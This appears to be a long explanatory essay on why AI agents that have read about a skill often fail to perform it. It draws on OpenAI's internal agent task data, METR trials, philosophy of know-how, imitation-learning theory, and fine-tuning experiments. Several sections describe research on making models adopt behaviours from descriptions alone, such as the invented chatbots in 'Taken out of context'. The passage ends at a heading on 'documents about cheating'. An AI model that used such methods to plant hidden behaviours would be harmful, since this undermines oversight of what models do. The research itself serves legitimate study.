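AI companies have records of many more real tasks than outside researchers can collect. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reported how often programming agents complete tasks from the company's own research staff. The share that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

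The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. Some of the figures below come from a Russian technology site's summary of the report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Completed by agents on their own (%) |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79 |
| Answering technical questions | 72 |
| Launching training runs | 35 |
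| Building environments for training and testing models | 29 |
| Writing the software that runs models for users | 25 |

The 25% for serving software is far below the 70% that GPT-5.5 scored on DeepSWE's programming problems a few months earlier. The jobs may differ in length and in how clearly they are described, so the comparison doesn't prove that serving software is unusually hard. But it suggests that a good score on self-contained programming problems is a poor predictor of how well a model will do on a company's own systems.

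Most of these requests have no hidden test, so OpenAI had to estimate success afterward. An earlier report in the series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), describes the method OpenAI used in September. An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome remained uncertain. If researchers tend to abandon failed attempts without comment, failures are more likely to be excluded, which makes the success rate too high.

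OpenAI updated the method for the November report, so figures from the two reports may not be comparable. In the six months covered by the earlier report, researchers stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. Success in those cases depends partly on the researcher's skill in noticing that the agent has gone wrong.

OpenAI notes that the trend is also hard to interpret because staff may give agents different tasks as the agents improve. The figures understate the improvement if researchers hand over harder work, and overstate it if researchers learn which jobs agents do well and choose those. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

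OpenAI sells these agents and has announced that it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so it benefits if progress looks rapid. But it also publishes weak results, including the unflattering 25%.

Naam uses such company data to argue that time horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

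The formula in the previous section gives a rough estimate of time horizons from these results, if we take three and six hours as the middle of OpenAI's two ranges. Success rates of 46% and 35% then imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes. The agents of October 2026 therefore did about as well on OpenAI's own research tasks as GPT-5 had done more than a year earlier on METR's test tasks, where its horizons were 137 and 25 minutes.

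Part of the difference comes from how the two organisations count human time. METR uses the times of generally skilled programmers, and Naam mentions an estimate that a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. OpenAI's researchers are specialists working on their own systems. If the estimates of their working time reflect this, adjusting for a tenfold difference in speed would reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to about three. Naam's comparison supports the view that real work is harder for agents than tests are, but much of the gap he found may come from the different ways of counting human time.

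### Open-source developers and maintainers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of AI tools that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and had on average five years' experience with them. They listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, such as fixing bugs, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

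The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Their mistake is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

The trial measured people working with AI, so it can't separate the model's ability from the programmers' skill in using it. The programmers also knew their projects very well, which left less for an assistant to contribute. The models they used are now long out of date.

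METR reported on a larger follow-up in February 2026. Returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out a slowdown. The design had also begun to fail because some programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. They stayed out of the trial or held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. If AI helps most on those tasks, the true time saving was larger.

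METR has also checked whether code that passes a benchmark's tests is good enough to use. In a small 2025 study, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from the open-source projects in the trial. It passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the solutions METR reviewed was ready to use without changes. Typical faults were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code.

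*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a later, larger study. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. They also accepted only about two-thirds of the human-written fixes that had originally gone into the projects, and the figure of one half is adjusted for this.

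The agents had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human contributor would, and the newest agents dated from 2025. Later models may do better. But even a perfect score on hidden tests would not show that a maintainer would accept the code, because the tests check only what the program does, and a maintainer also has to be able to read and change the code.

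## What philosophy, psychology and learning theory say about knowing and doing

Advice on writing tests, documentation and readable code is easy to find, so the models whose code the maintainers rejected had almost certainly trained on a lot of it and could probably have recited it. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked why knowing such advice isn't enough to follow it. More recently, the question has been taken up by researchers in learning theory, the mathematics of what a learner can get out of a given kind of data.

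### Knowing how and knowing that

Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, complained that philosophers had neglected the familiar difference between knowing that something is the case, such as that a bishop moves diagonally, and knowing how to do something, such as play chess. The opponents he called intellectualists held that acting intelligently consists of considering the right facts or rules and then acting on them.

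He asks the reader to imagine a clever chess player who tells a poor one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The poor player learns to recite them all correctly, but he may still play badly. The right maxim may not occur to him when he needs it. If it does, he may not see that it fits the position, or how to apply it.

An intellectualist could reply that the poor player lacks one more piece of information, about when to use which maxim. Ryle meant his regress argument to block this reply. He starts by supposing, for the sake of argument, that every intelligent act requires the person to consider a suitable rule first.

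1. To make a good move, the player must consider a rule about chess.
2. Considering rules is also something people do well or badly, since the player may settle on a rule that doesn't fit.
3. To consider the chess rule well, the player must therefore first consider a rule about choosing rules.
4. The player can do that badly too, so it requires yet another rule, and so on for ever.
5. The player would never get as far as moving a piece. People do make good moves, so the supposition is false.

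Ryle compares this to a world where people can get money only by borrowing it. If nobody had any to begin with, nobody could lend any.

Ryle's second example, which he takes from Lewis Carroll, is a pupil who understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows from the premises. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this and recites it with the rest, but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. Adding more statements of the same kind won't help. Ryle concludes that knowing a rule of inference means being able to make the inference.

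The regress argument is weak because it assumes that people must consider knowledge before using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives an example from the philosopher Carl Ginet. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door. They use the knowledge that this opens it, but they don't think about doors or knobs. If facts can guide action directly, the regress never starts. Other versions of the argument assume only that using a fact takes know-how. Critics answer that this could create a regress for Ryle too, because using know-how might then take further know-how.

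The regress works as an argument against the idea that people consult a rule before every intelligent act, and some scholars think Ryle wanted to show no more than that. It probably doesn't refute the idea that know-how is some kind of knowledge of facts. Julia Tanney argues in *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, which accompanies the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Ryle, that both sides of the modern debate misread him. She says he used "knowing how" and "knowing that" in a technical sense to argue against one particular theory, not to name two kinds of mental state.

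Even the narrower conclusion matters for AI agents. A computer avoids the regress because its processor carries out instructions without looking up how to do so. A language model with a manual in its prompt has to use its parameters to find the relevant line and turn it into a command. A longer manual may make that easier, for instance by splitting a step into smaller ones, but the text can't do it by itself.

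### Know-how as knowledge of facts

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism in *Knowing How* (2001). They started from grammar. To know where to find a newspaper is to know a fact that answers the question "where can I find one?", and English sentences about knowing how to do something have the same form. On their account, as *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* simplifies it, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride, and she knows this "under a practical mode of presentation".

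They need the second condition because a beginner can know a correct answer to the question "how could I swim?" without being able to swim. For example, a swimming instructor could point at a swimmer and truthfully tell the beginner, "That is a way you could swim."

A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. Suppose John sees a man in a mirror and believes that the man's trousers are on fire, without realising that he is looking at himself. Once he realises this, he still believes the same thing about the same man, but he now thinks of the man as himself and reaches for water. Stanley and Williamson hold that, similarly, the beginner and the swimmer know the same fact, but only the swimmer thinks of it practically.

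The main objection is that nobody has explained what it is to think of a fact practically, except as knowing how to do the thing. Noë (2005) argues in *Against intellectualism* that the account replaces Ryle's two kinds of knowledge with two ways of knowing a fact, but draws the line between them in the same place. He also calls the argument for practical modes circular. There are independent reasons to think that both beliefs in John's case concern the same fact, but the only reason to think so in the bicycle case is that intellectualism requires it.

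Glick, in *Practical modes of presentation*, defends Stanley and Williamson on this last point. Their argument from grammar is an independent reason for their view, so Noë's objection is incomplete until someone shows where that argument fails. (It may fail for Russian, which has a separate verb, *umet'*, for being able to do something. A Russian speaker can say without contradiction that John knows how people play the piano but can't play it.) But Glick has a different objection to their view. Someone who can use a hammer may well be able to think about hammering in a special way, but that way of thinking may come from having learned to hammer, in which case it doesn't explain the skill.

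Carlotta Pavese has proposed a clearer account of practical thinking, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that compares it to a computer program. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations that a particular machine can perform, so a system that represents a task in this way can perform it. On this account, instructions are enough when they break the task into steps the reader can already carry out and combine. "Rerun the tests" is such a step for most programming agents, but "make the code easy to maintain" isn't a single operation for anyone.

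Both camps expect much the same of a learner who has only read about a skill. Ryle would say the reader has facts but lacks an ability, which more facts won't supply but training might. By training he means exercises together with criticism, examples and advice. Stanley and Williamson would say the reader may know the right fact but doesn't yet think of it in a practical way. Both views are consistent with a model reciting a manual and then failing to operate the program. They are also consistent with a model succeeding after reading, since Ryle could say it already knew how to apply what it read. Experiments on AI agents are therefore unlikely to settle the philosophical dispute, but they can show how much a given model gains from reading and from practice, which neither theory predicts.

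### Knowledge that people can't put into words

In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) argues that many skills cannot be fully described in a manual, because people know things they cannot put into words. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may even have a wrong theory about it.

Polanyi explains this by saying that a skilled person attends to the whole performance and relies on its parts without attending to them. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. A study of the cyclist's movements can identify some of the parts. But a learner who has practised each part must still find out how to coordinate them, and Polanyi thinks teaching always leaves such a gap for the pupil to bridge.

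He finds the same structure in skills of judgement. A medical student can learn the symptoms of every disease from textbooks, but the knowledge is useless until she learns to apply it at the bedside. Recognising people is similar. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of a suspected accomplice, but he identified the man from a film of him walking.

If Polanyi is right, training text will contain few descriptions of such knowledge. That doesn't mean the text lacks it altogether. A programmer who can't explain what makes code readable can still write readable code, and a model can train on the result. Demonstrations may therefore carry knowledge that descriptions leave out. They also have gaps of their own: a finished program doesn't include the versions its author tried and threw away. (A more recent argument, about learning the saxophone, belongs with the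 evidence on training by practice.)

### From stated rules to fast procedures

In psychology, *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (Anderson, 1982) divides learning a skill into two major stages. In the declarative stage, the learner holds facts about the task in memory and works out what to do from them. Hambrick's (1998) summary of the paper describes performance at this stage as full of errors and demanding on memory, because the learner has to keep rehearsing the facts. In the procedural stage, the knowledge is part of the procedure, and the learner no longer has to interpret it.

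Anderson writes procedures as production rules, each pairing a condition with an action. Practice turns facts into such rules in a process he calls knowledge compilation, which has two parts. Composition merges a series of rules into one, and proceduralization builds the facts into the rule so that the learner doesn't have to recall them.

Suppose someone is learning to search a project's files from the terminal. At first she recalls that `grep` finds text, then that the option `-r` makes it look inside subfolders, then that `-n` prints line numbers, and finally she types the command. Each step combines a general rule, such as "to use a command, recall its options", with a fact from the manual. Composition turns the four steps into one, and proceduralization builds the facts into it. She ends up with a single rule: if the goal is to find where some text occurs in a project, type `grep -rn`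 and the text. The new rule is faster but narrower, so she has to go back to the manual to use a different search program.

Anderson's later version of the theory, in *ACT* (1996), kept the division between facts and production rules and added that complex thought arises from a great many small units of both.

On this account, a learner who has only read can make a slow and unreliable start, whereas Ryle's chess player is nearly helpless. Practice then changes the form of what the learner knows. An agent with a manual in its prompt resembles a person in the declarative stage, since it has to interpret the text again on every job. Training that changes its parameters could serve the same function as compilation. The parallel is loose, though, because a language model reads a manual in seconds and doesn't need to rehearse it, so the strain on memory that makes human beginners slow may have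 no close equivalent.

Anderson treats stated knowledge mainly as the raw material for procedures. By contrast, *A Model of Knowledge-Based Skill Acquisition*, a paper on a computer simulation of learning, proposes that stated knowledge has two important functions for a learner, detecting errors and correcting them. The simulation learned skills in three domains with the help of abstract principles, concrete facts and messages from a tutor.

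The difference affects when reading should help. If a learner turns stated knowledge into action, it should improve the first attempt. If the learner uses it to catch errors, much of the benefit comes after an attempt has gone wrong, and a learner who never attempts anything gets little from it. In the date-parsing job, for instance, the rule that an edit mustn't break other tests helped the agent see that its first fix was wrong, but didn't help it choose that fix.

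An agent can also fail to detect an error, or detect it and fail to correct it. The agent in Epoch AI's pilot experiment missed its error, while the Princeton team's agents detected their faults but left most of them in place. Later experiments measure such gaps between what a model can state and what it does.

### Why a copied expert goes wrong

Learning theorists ask how well a learner can do after seeing only a record of an expert at work, such as a log of terminal commands. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the model to choose what the expert chose in each recorded situation. Pretraining on such logs works in much the same way.

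Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell calculated how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). They considered a job with T steps, where each step gets a penalty between 0 and 1, and 1 means the step is completely wasted. In the situations the expert encounters, the learner's choice differs from the expert's with an average probability of ε (epsilon).

One mistake can put the learner in a situation that the expert never got into. The records contain nothing about what to do there, so in the worst case the learner wastes every remaining step. The first mistake can happen at any of T steps, with a probability that averages at most ε per step, and it wastes at most T steps. On average, the learner therefore wastes at most T × ε × T, or T²ε, more steps than the expert.

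Now suppose an expert watches the learner work and supplies the right action in each situation the learner reaches. After the learner trains on these corrections, ε is its error rate in the situations it reaches itself, including those that follow its mistakes. If it can also recover from any mistake by losing only about one step, it loses only about T × ε steps in total.

The table gives both limits for an error rate of one in a thousand (ε = 0.001).

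| Steps in the job (T) | Records only (T²ε) | Corrected in its own situations (Tε) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 40 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

In a 100-step job, the learner that has only copied records may waste up to ten steps on average, and the corrected learner up to a tenth of a step. In a 1,000-step job, the limit for the learner that has only copied records is all 1,000 steps, so the theory guarantees nothing about how well it will do.

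These are upper limits. If the risk of a first mistake is the same at every step, and the copier loses everything after it, the average loss over 100 steps is about 5. The comparison also favours the corrected learner by giving both the same ε, although the corrected learner must master a wider range of situations. And a learner can't always recover from a mistake by losing only one step. If an agent sends a bank transfer twice, it may not be able to get the money back, even if it knows the right next action. When one mistake can ruin the rest of the job, the limit for the corrected learner is T²ε again.

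Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell (2011) tested the idea on a racing game in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A program learned to steer a kart by imitating a person. More laps of good driving helped little because they were all alike and contained few examples of recovering from mistakes. When the person instead supplied the right steering for situations the program had driven into, it stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of training.

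Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that many researchers had been too pessimistic for over a decade in treating the T² limit as a basic weakness of learning from records. The limit is correct for a given ε, but ε depends on the data. Longer jobs produce longer records, which contain more examples of the expert's choices. If the learner applies the same rule at every step, ε can fall roughly in proportion to 1/T for a fixed number of records, so T²ε grows only in proportion to T.

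Foster and colleagues proved this growth rate for experts who always do the same thing in the same situation. The learner must maximise the log-probability of the expert's actions, which is also the objective in pretraining. If the total score for a job has a fixed maximum, such as one point for passing, the number of records needed doesn't have to grow with the job's length. They also proved that correction by an expert can't improve on this without further assumptions about the task or the learner.

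A model that has learned only from records may therefore still succeed at long jobs. But the guarantee requires enough records for the task and a learner that can represent how the expert chooses. The second requirement fails when the expert acts on something the learner can't see.

### Mistaking an action for evidence

*Shaking the foundations*, by Pedro Ortega and colleagues (2021), analyses how a model trained on other people's records may treat its own actions as evidence about the world. The following invented example illustrates this.

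A website is down because one of two servers, A or B, has failed, and each is equally likely. In the training logs, technicians usually knew which server had failed, perhaps from a phone call that the logs don't mention, and they restarted the right one 95% of the time. A model trained on these logs learns that technicians restart each server half the time, and that when they restart A, there is a 95% probability that A had failed.

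Now the model is in charge and hasn't had a phone call, so it restarts A as a guess. But a model that only continues text treats the log as if a technician had restarted A, and so infers a 95% chance that A was the faulty server. Suppose it then runs a status check that is right 80% of the time, and the check shows that the site is still down. The model still puts the chance that it restarted the right server at 0.95 × 0.2 / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8), or about 83%. A model that treated the restart as a guess would start from 50% and arrive at 20%.

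Ortega and colleagues call such errors delusions. To avoid them, a system has to treat its own actions as interventions. It chose them using what it already knew, so they are not new evidence about the hidden facts. In the notation of causal inference, it should use the probability of a fault in A given *do*(restart A), which is 50%, instead of the probability given that someone restarted A.

They also propose a training method that teaches the difference, but it requires a teacher who responds to what the learner does. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a fixed set of records isn't enough for this method. The argument applies when the records leave out something the expert knew. If the technician had written "B is fine, restarting A", a model could learn that the choice depended on the phone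 call.

### Learning to experiment from records

A learner could also avoid the problem by finding out for itself what the expert knew. Lampinen and colleagues asked whether someone could learn to carry out new experiments successfully by reading about past ones. Many researchers doubted it, because observing that two things occur together doesn't reveal which causes which. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had argued that systems trained on data alone can learn only such associations.

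Their argument divides a task into two parts. In each record, an expert first tests every variable in a system, then uses the results to reach a goal. The testing can follow the same routine every time, so it is easy to copy. Repeating that routine in a new system gives a learner the information it needs to work out what causes what. The learner must then use the results as the expert did, which it can in principle also learn from records.

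The records are better than ordinary observations because they consist of someone else's experiments. Lampinen and colleagues note that the data in a scientific paper don't become observational just because we read the paper instead of writing it. The experts' method also removes the cause of the delusion in the server example. An expert who starts by testing everything doesn't need private knowledge, and the record includes the results that led to the final choice.

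The test of this argument used a small simulated system of five variables, A to E, some of which affected others. The pattern of causes changed in every episode. The learner had five steps in which to set variables and watch what happened, and then had to make a particular variable as large as possible. It trained only by imitating an expert's recorded actions. D did not affect E, even indirectly, in any of the training systems.

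The researchers then let it act in systems where D was the strongest influence on E. It earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simpler ones, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value during the tests or relying on correlations. It had therefore learned something more general than a list of the causes in its training data.

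In a variant with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the expert tested only those. The learner soon tested the right five too, even when the cue marked a combination that had never appeared in training. This variant is closer to real work, where nobody has time to test everything. For example, an agent repairing a date parser has to guess which files are relevant.

A harder series of tasks used pictures of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode the learner earned a reward for picking up an object that was unique in one of these features, but it wasn't told which feature counted. It could first experiment by using a magic wand to make an object unique in, say, shape, then picking it up to see whether a reward followed. In the last round it had no wand and had to choose among objects that were each unique in a different way. The learner succeeded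 with new combinations of features, and in a version where the experiments were harder than any in its training.

The learner learned much more readily when it also had to predict written explanations during training, such as a sentence stating that the hidden feature was shape and that this object was the only square one. In a separate test, the rewarded object in every training episode was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards didn't reveal which feature counted. Learners that had predicted explanations about shape later chose by shape, and the same held for the other features. Unlike demonstrations, the descriptions determined which of several equally good interpretations the learner adopted.

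Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. They described the objects in words and put four worked examples in the prompt. In these examples the important feature was always one of two, such as colour or shape. The model could then work out through its own experiments when a third feature was the important one, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had chosen the examples because they worked well on the first two features, so an ordinary prompt might do worse.

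All this works only if the learner can act when it faces the new system. In a follow-up experiment, watching the new system's variables wasn't enough, and the learner had to set them itself. Training on records can therefore teach a learner how to find things out, but it can't supply the answers for a system that nobody has recorded. For example, reading about debugging may have taught the date-parsing agent to rerun all the tests, but it had to run them to find the broken one.

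The experiments differ greatly from everyday programming. The systems were small and had no feedback loops, the possible actions were few, and the learner had a practically unlimited supply of records from a nearly perfect expert. Real logs are messier, and many leave out the reasons for what people did. Lampinen and colleagues expect that models which also train on their own actions will generally develop more robust strategies, partly because, as Ross and Bagnell described, good examples alone give a learner little help once it has strayed from them.

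## Training a model on descriptions and on demonstrations

A language model trained on a description of a behaviour will sometimes perform the behaviour, but much less reliably than it can repeat the description. Descriptions have a stronger effect when the model also trains on demonstrations, even demonstrations of other tasks.

The effects of descriptions and demonstrations are hard to separate in programming, because much of the text about programming contains programs. Unlike a book about cycling, a Python tutorial includes examples of the skill itself, and GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, holds tens of millions of projects. A single program can also demonstrate one thing and describe another. A function that calculates the slope of a line demonstrates how to write such a function, but it also describes how to calculate a slope, which someone could do by hand.

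### What Codex gained from finished code

The early Codex models show how much a model can gain from other people's programs. GPT models solved almost none of the Python problems that Chen and colleagues wrote, but after training on code they solved up to 28.8%. GPT-J, another group's model, whose training text was about 8% code, solved 11.4%. A Codex model with a twentieth of GPT-J's parameters solved 13.2%, so the amount of code seems to have mattered more than the model's size.

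A second round of training, on short, correctly written functions, raised the largest model's score to 37.7%. The functions came from programming contests and open-source projects. They were much more like the test problems than the average GitHub file is, since that file may be a configuration script or stored data.

Chen and colleagues had expected ordinary text to help too, since the problems are stated in English. But models that started from GPT learned faster and ended up no better than models trained on code from scratch. This suggests that a model with enough code gains little in the end from training on ordinary text first. It doesn't mean that descriptions are useless, because the Python files contain plenty of English in their comments.

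Codex learned from hundreds of millions of lines of code, far more than a programmer reads in a career, but Chen and colleagues still expected a strong student to beat it after one introductory course. They also tested Codex on problems built from simple steps, such as converting text to lowercase and removing every third character. Each added step cut its success rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a person who can combine two steps can usually combine five.

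Codex also wrote worse code than it was capable of when the code in the prompt contained subtle bugs, even if the prompt told it to write correct code. This is to be expected from training on existing files, where buggy code tends to come with more buggy code. An agent that has just written a faulty first draft is in a similar position, because it is also working from buggy code.

### Tracing answers back to the training text

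In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated which parts of the training text two models use, which Codex's scores don't measure. The models, from the company Cohere, have 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, then ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer.

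A document's influence is how much the answer's log-probability would change if the document counted slightly more in training. Retraining the model for every document would take far too long, so Ruis and colleagues used an approximation, −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ). Here θ is the model's parameters, f is the log-probability of the answer, L is the model's error in predicting document x, and H describes how the error over the whole training set curves as the parameters change. Roughly, the formula estimates how the document would shift the parameters and how much that shift would affect the answer.

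For 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, the 500 most influential documents included one that stated the answer. For the mathematical questions, this happened only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. The influential documents for those questions tended to show how to do that kind of calculation. For all 20 questions about slopes, the larger model's top 100 documents included a method written as code or as a formula. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, as one would expect if the model had learned a procedure and applied it to different numbers.

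Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, appeared among the most influential ten times as often as chance would predict. Other code was also overrepresented, both among the most influential documents and among those that made correct answers less likely.

The 5 million documents are a small sample of the pretraining text, so the method could have missed rare documents that contained the exact answers. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the sample did contain the answers to many individual steps, and the documents with those answers didn't rank highly in influence. The influential documents included both explanations and worked solutions, which is a larger problem for comparing reading with doing. The study therefore shows that models draw on procedures, but not whether a description of a procedure would have been enough.

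### Training on descriptions alone

To isolate the effect of descriptions, researchers have to keep demonstrations out of the training text. They usually invent something and fine-tune a model on statements about it, so they know exactly what the training text contains about it. However, the behaviours they test are simple, and the models are often small or old.

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented seven chatbots. For example, Pangolin answers every question in German, and Aardvark responds to the name of a country with its international calling code. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of these chatbots, without any examples of their answers. They then gave the model a chatbot's name and a question, and checked whether it answered as that chatbot would. The prompt didn't mention the chatbot's task, and the model had to answer without first writing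 out what it had learned about the chatbot.

| Fine-tuning text | Correct behaviour (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| 300 copies of one description per chatbot | At most 6 |
| 300 paraphrases per chatbot | 17 |

Berglund and colleagues think the difference between 2% and 6% is noise in the grading. Repeating a sentence 300 times therefore had little or no effect, while rewording it 300 times had a clear one. Adding demonstrations of three other chatbots, but no paraphrases, didn't help.

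The researchers don't know why paraphrases matter so much, but another result may help explain it. A model trained on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" doesn't become more likely to give his name when completing a sentence that begins "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". What a model learns from one sentence may be tied closely to its wording, and paraphrases may help it recall the same fact from differently worded prompts.

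The models were much better at recalling the descriptions than at acting on them. With enough data, even the smallest model learned to state almost perfectly what each chatbot did, including in response to new prompts. Larger models were better at acting on the descriptions, but this became much harder when they had to combine facts. When the prompt named only the company behind a chatbot, and a separate document linked the two, the best model scored 9%.

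GPT-3 could already do the tasks after pretraining, so the descriptions only had to specify when to do each one. It still usually failed, averaged over the seven chatbots. German was an exception. With one prompt, GPT-3 models answered most questions in German even when they had to combine two documents. Describing a task the model couldn't already do would be a harder test, and Berglund and colleagues list its absence as a limitation of their work.

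### Learning to follow instructions from training

Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, tried such a test, using small Python functions that they had generated at random. The code served as the description, and the behaviour was to work out the function's result for a given input. Suppose, for example, that the training text defines a function called Snurg, which doubles a number and then subtracts three if the result is more than ten. After training, a prompt gives the model only the name and the number 8, and the correct answer is 13. (The function is invented, but the test works this way.)

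Training on the code alone produced little or no ability to do this. Cook and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages:

1. The model trains on the code of 100 functions, together with 30 worked examples of each.
2. It trains on the code of 100 new functions, without any examples.

Both stages use ordinary text prediction. For the code, the model minimises −log p(s | c), where s is the code and c is a prompt that refers to it. For the worked examples, it minimises −log p(y | c, x), where x is the input and y is the solution. The second stage trains only on code, so whatever the model can do with the new functions must come from their code and from what it learned in stage one about how code relates to results.

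After both stages, Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, gave the right result 37% of the time for functions it had never seen in use. Training on a function's code, in five passes over the data, was about as useful as training on up to 100 worked examples of that function. But stage one itself used 3,000 worked examples, so the method reduces the total number of examples needed only when there are many new functions to learn.

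The reverse order also worked. Models trained first on the code of all the functions and then on using half of them became better at using the other half. Reinforcement learning was more effective than imitation in the second step, because models trained to imitate worked solutions began by memorising them.

Descriptions in Python worked better than the same instructions in English, especially for smaller models. Varying the wording of the prompts that introduced each description was essential, as in the chatbot experiment. Models still did better when the code was in their context, so Cook and colleagues describe the training as a noisy way to program a model.

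These results fit Ryle's example of the chess player quite well. A player who has never applied a maxim gains little from learning another, but with enough practice at turning maxims into moves, he may be able to use a new one straight away. The model can calculate each function, though, without having to act and see what happens.

### When descriptions and demonstrations disagree

Real training text often contains advice that people don't follow; a style guide may forbid something that half of all programs do. Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, Don't Show*, tested how models respond to such conflicts. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on conversations in which an assistant helped with broken objects but refused to give medical advice. They added statements that the assistant should give medical advice about certain body parts, none of which appeared in the conversations.

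The statements had only a slight effect, raising the natural logarithm of the odds that the model would start to give advice by 0.58 on average. Meinke and Evans compare this to going from a 1% chance to 3%, but an increase of 0.58 would raise a 1% chance to about 1.8%. Either way, the model almost always refused, as it had in the conversations.

In a second experiment, models wrote short profiles of teachers. In the demonstrations, 80% of the teachers from one continent were men, while the descriptions stated that nearly all teachers in one country on that continent were women. (Other runs reversed the sexes.) The effect was again measured in log odds. If a model would otherwise have made 20% of that country's teachers women, the average shift would raise this to about 25% for the smallest GPT-3 model and only about 30% for the largest, which has over 400 times as many parameters. For Llama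 2 7B, it would rise to about 52%. A model that followed only the descriptions would reach around 90%.

The descriptions therefore had less effect than the demonstrations, or at best the same effect, even though the descriptions named the exact country and the demonstrations covered only its neighbours. The effect persisted, though more weakly, when the prompt named a capital city instead of the country, so it did not depend only on matching words. This suggests that the models had learned something about the content of the statements.

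Descriptions can be more useful when demonstrations are unbalanced than when they contradict each other. Cook and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ciphers that shift each letter along the alphabet by a set number of places. When most of the demonstrations used a few common shifts, the model did worse on others. Training on code that implements the cipher instead made it more consistent across shifts, and training on both gave the best results. The model learned the general rule from the code and practiced applying it on the examples. In Lampinen and colleagues' study of learning from records, written explanations similarly determined which of several possible rules a learner took from its examples.

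### A head start for later training

A description may make a behaviour easier to train even if it hardly changes what the model does. Berglund and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning on a Llama model. The English prompt named Pangolin and asked for a film review, without mentioning German. A review earned up to 1 point for being positive and 10 points for being in German.

A model that had read about all the chatbots except Pangolin learned to write very positive reviews, but it never discovered the larger reward for answering in German, and its score levelled off at 0.94. A model that had also read about Pangolin was soon answering in German 88% of the time, and its average score reached 9.16. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model produces at least occasionally, and the description made German answers common enough for training to reinforce them.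 After that, the model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so the description no longer mattered much.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, found a similar advantage without reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of a chatbot called Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They then trained it in seven rounds of 50 answers, with more of these words in each round. After four rounds, half the words in its own answers began with vowels, while a model not trained on the descriptions needed all seven rounds to reach that level.

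The model trained on descriptions therefore needed three fewer rounds, or 150 fewer examples. But Imran and colleagues found no such benefit in the smaller GPT-4o mini, and they tested only one behaviour. They also gave the comparison model no other fine-tuning in place of the descriptions, and fine-tuning on the descriptions made the other model's answers shorter. Some of the difference might come from that extra training rather than from the content of the descriptions. The German experiment is more convincing because both models had trained on nearly the same text.

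### Documents about cheating

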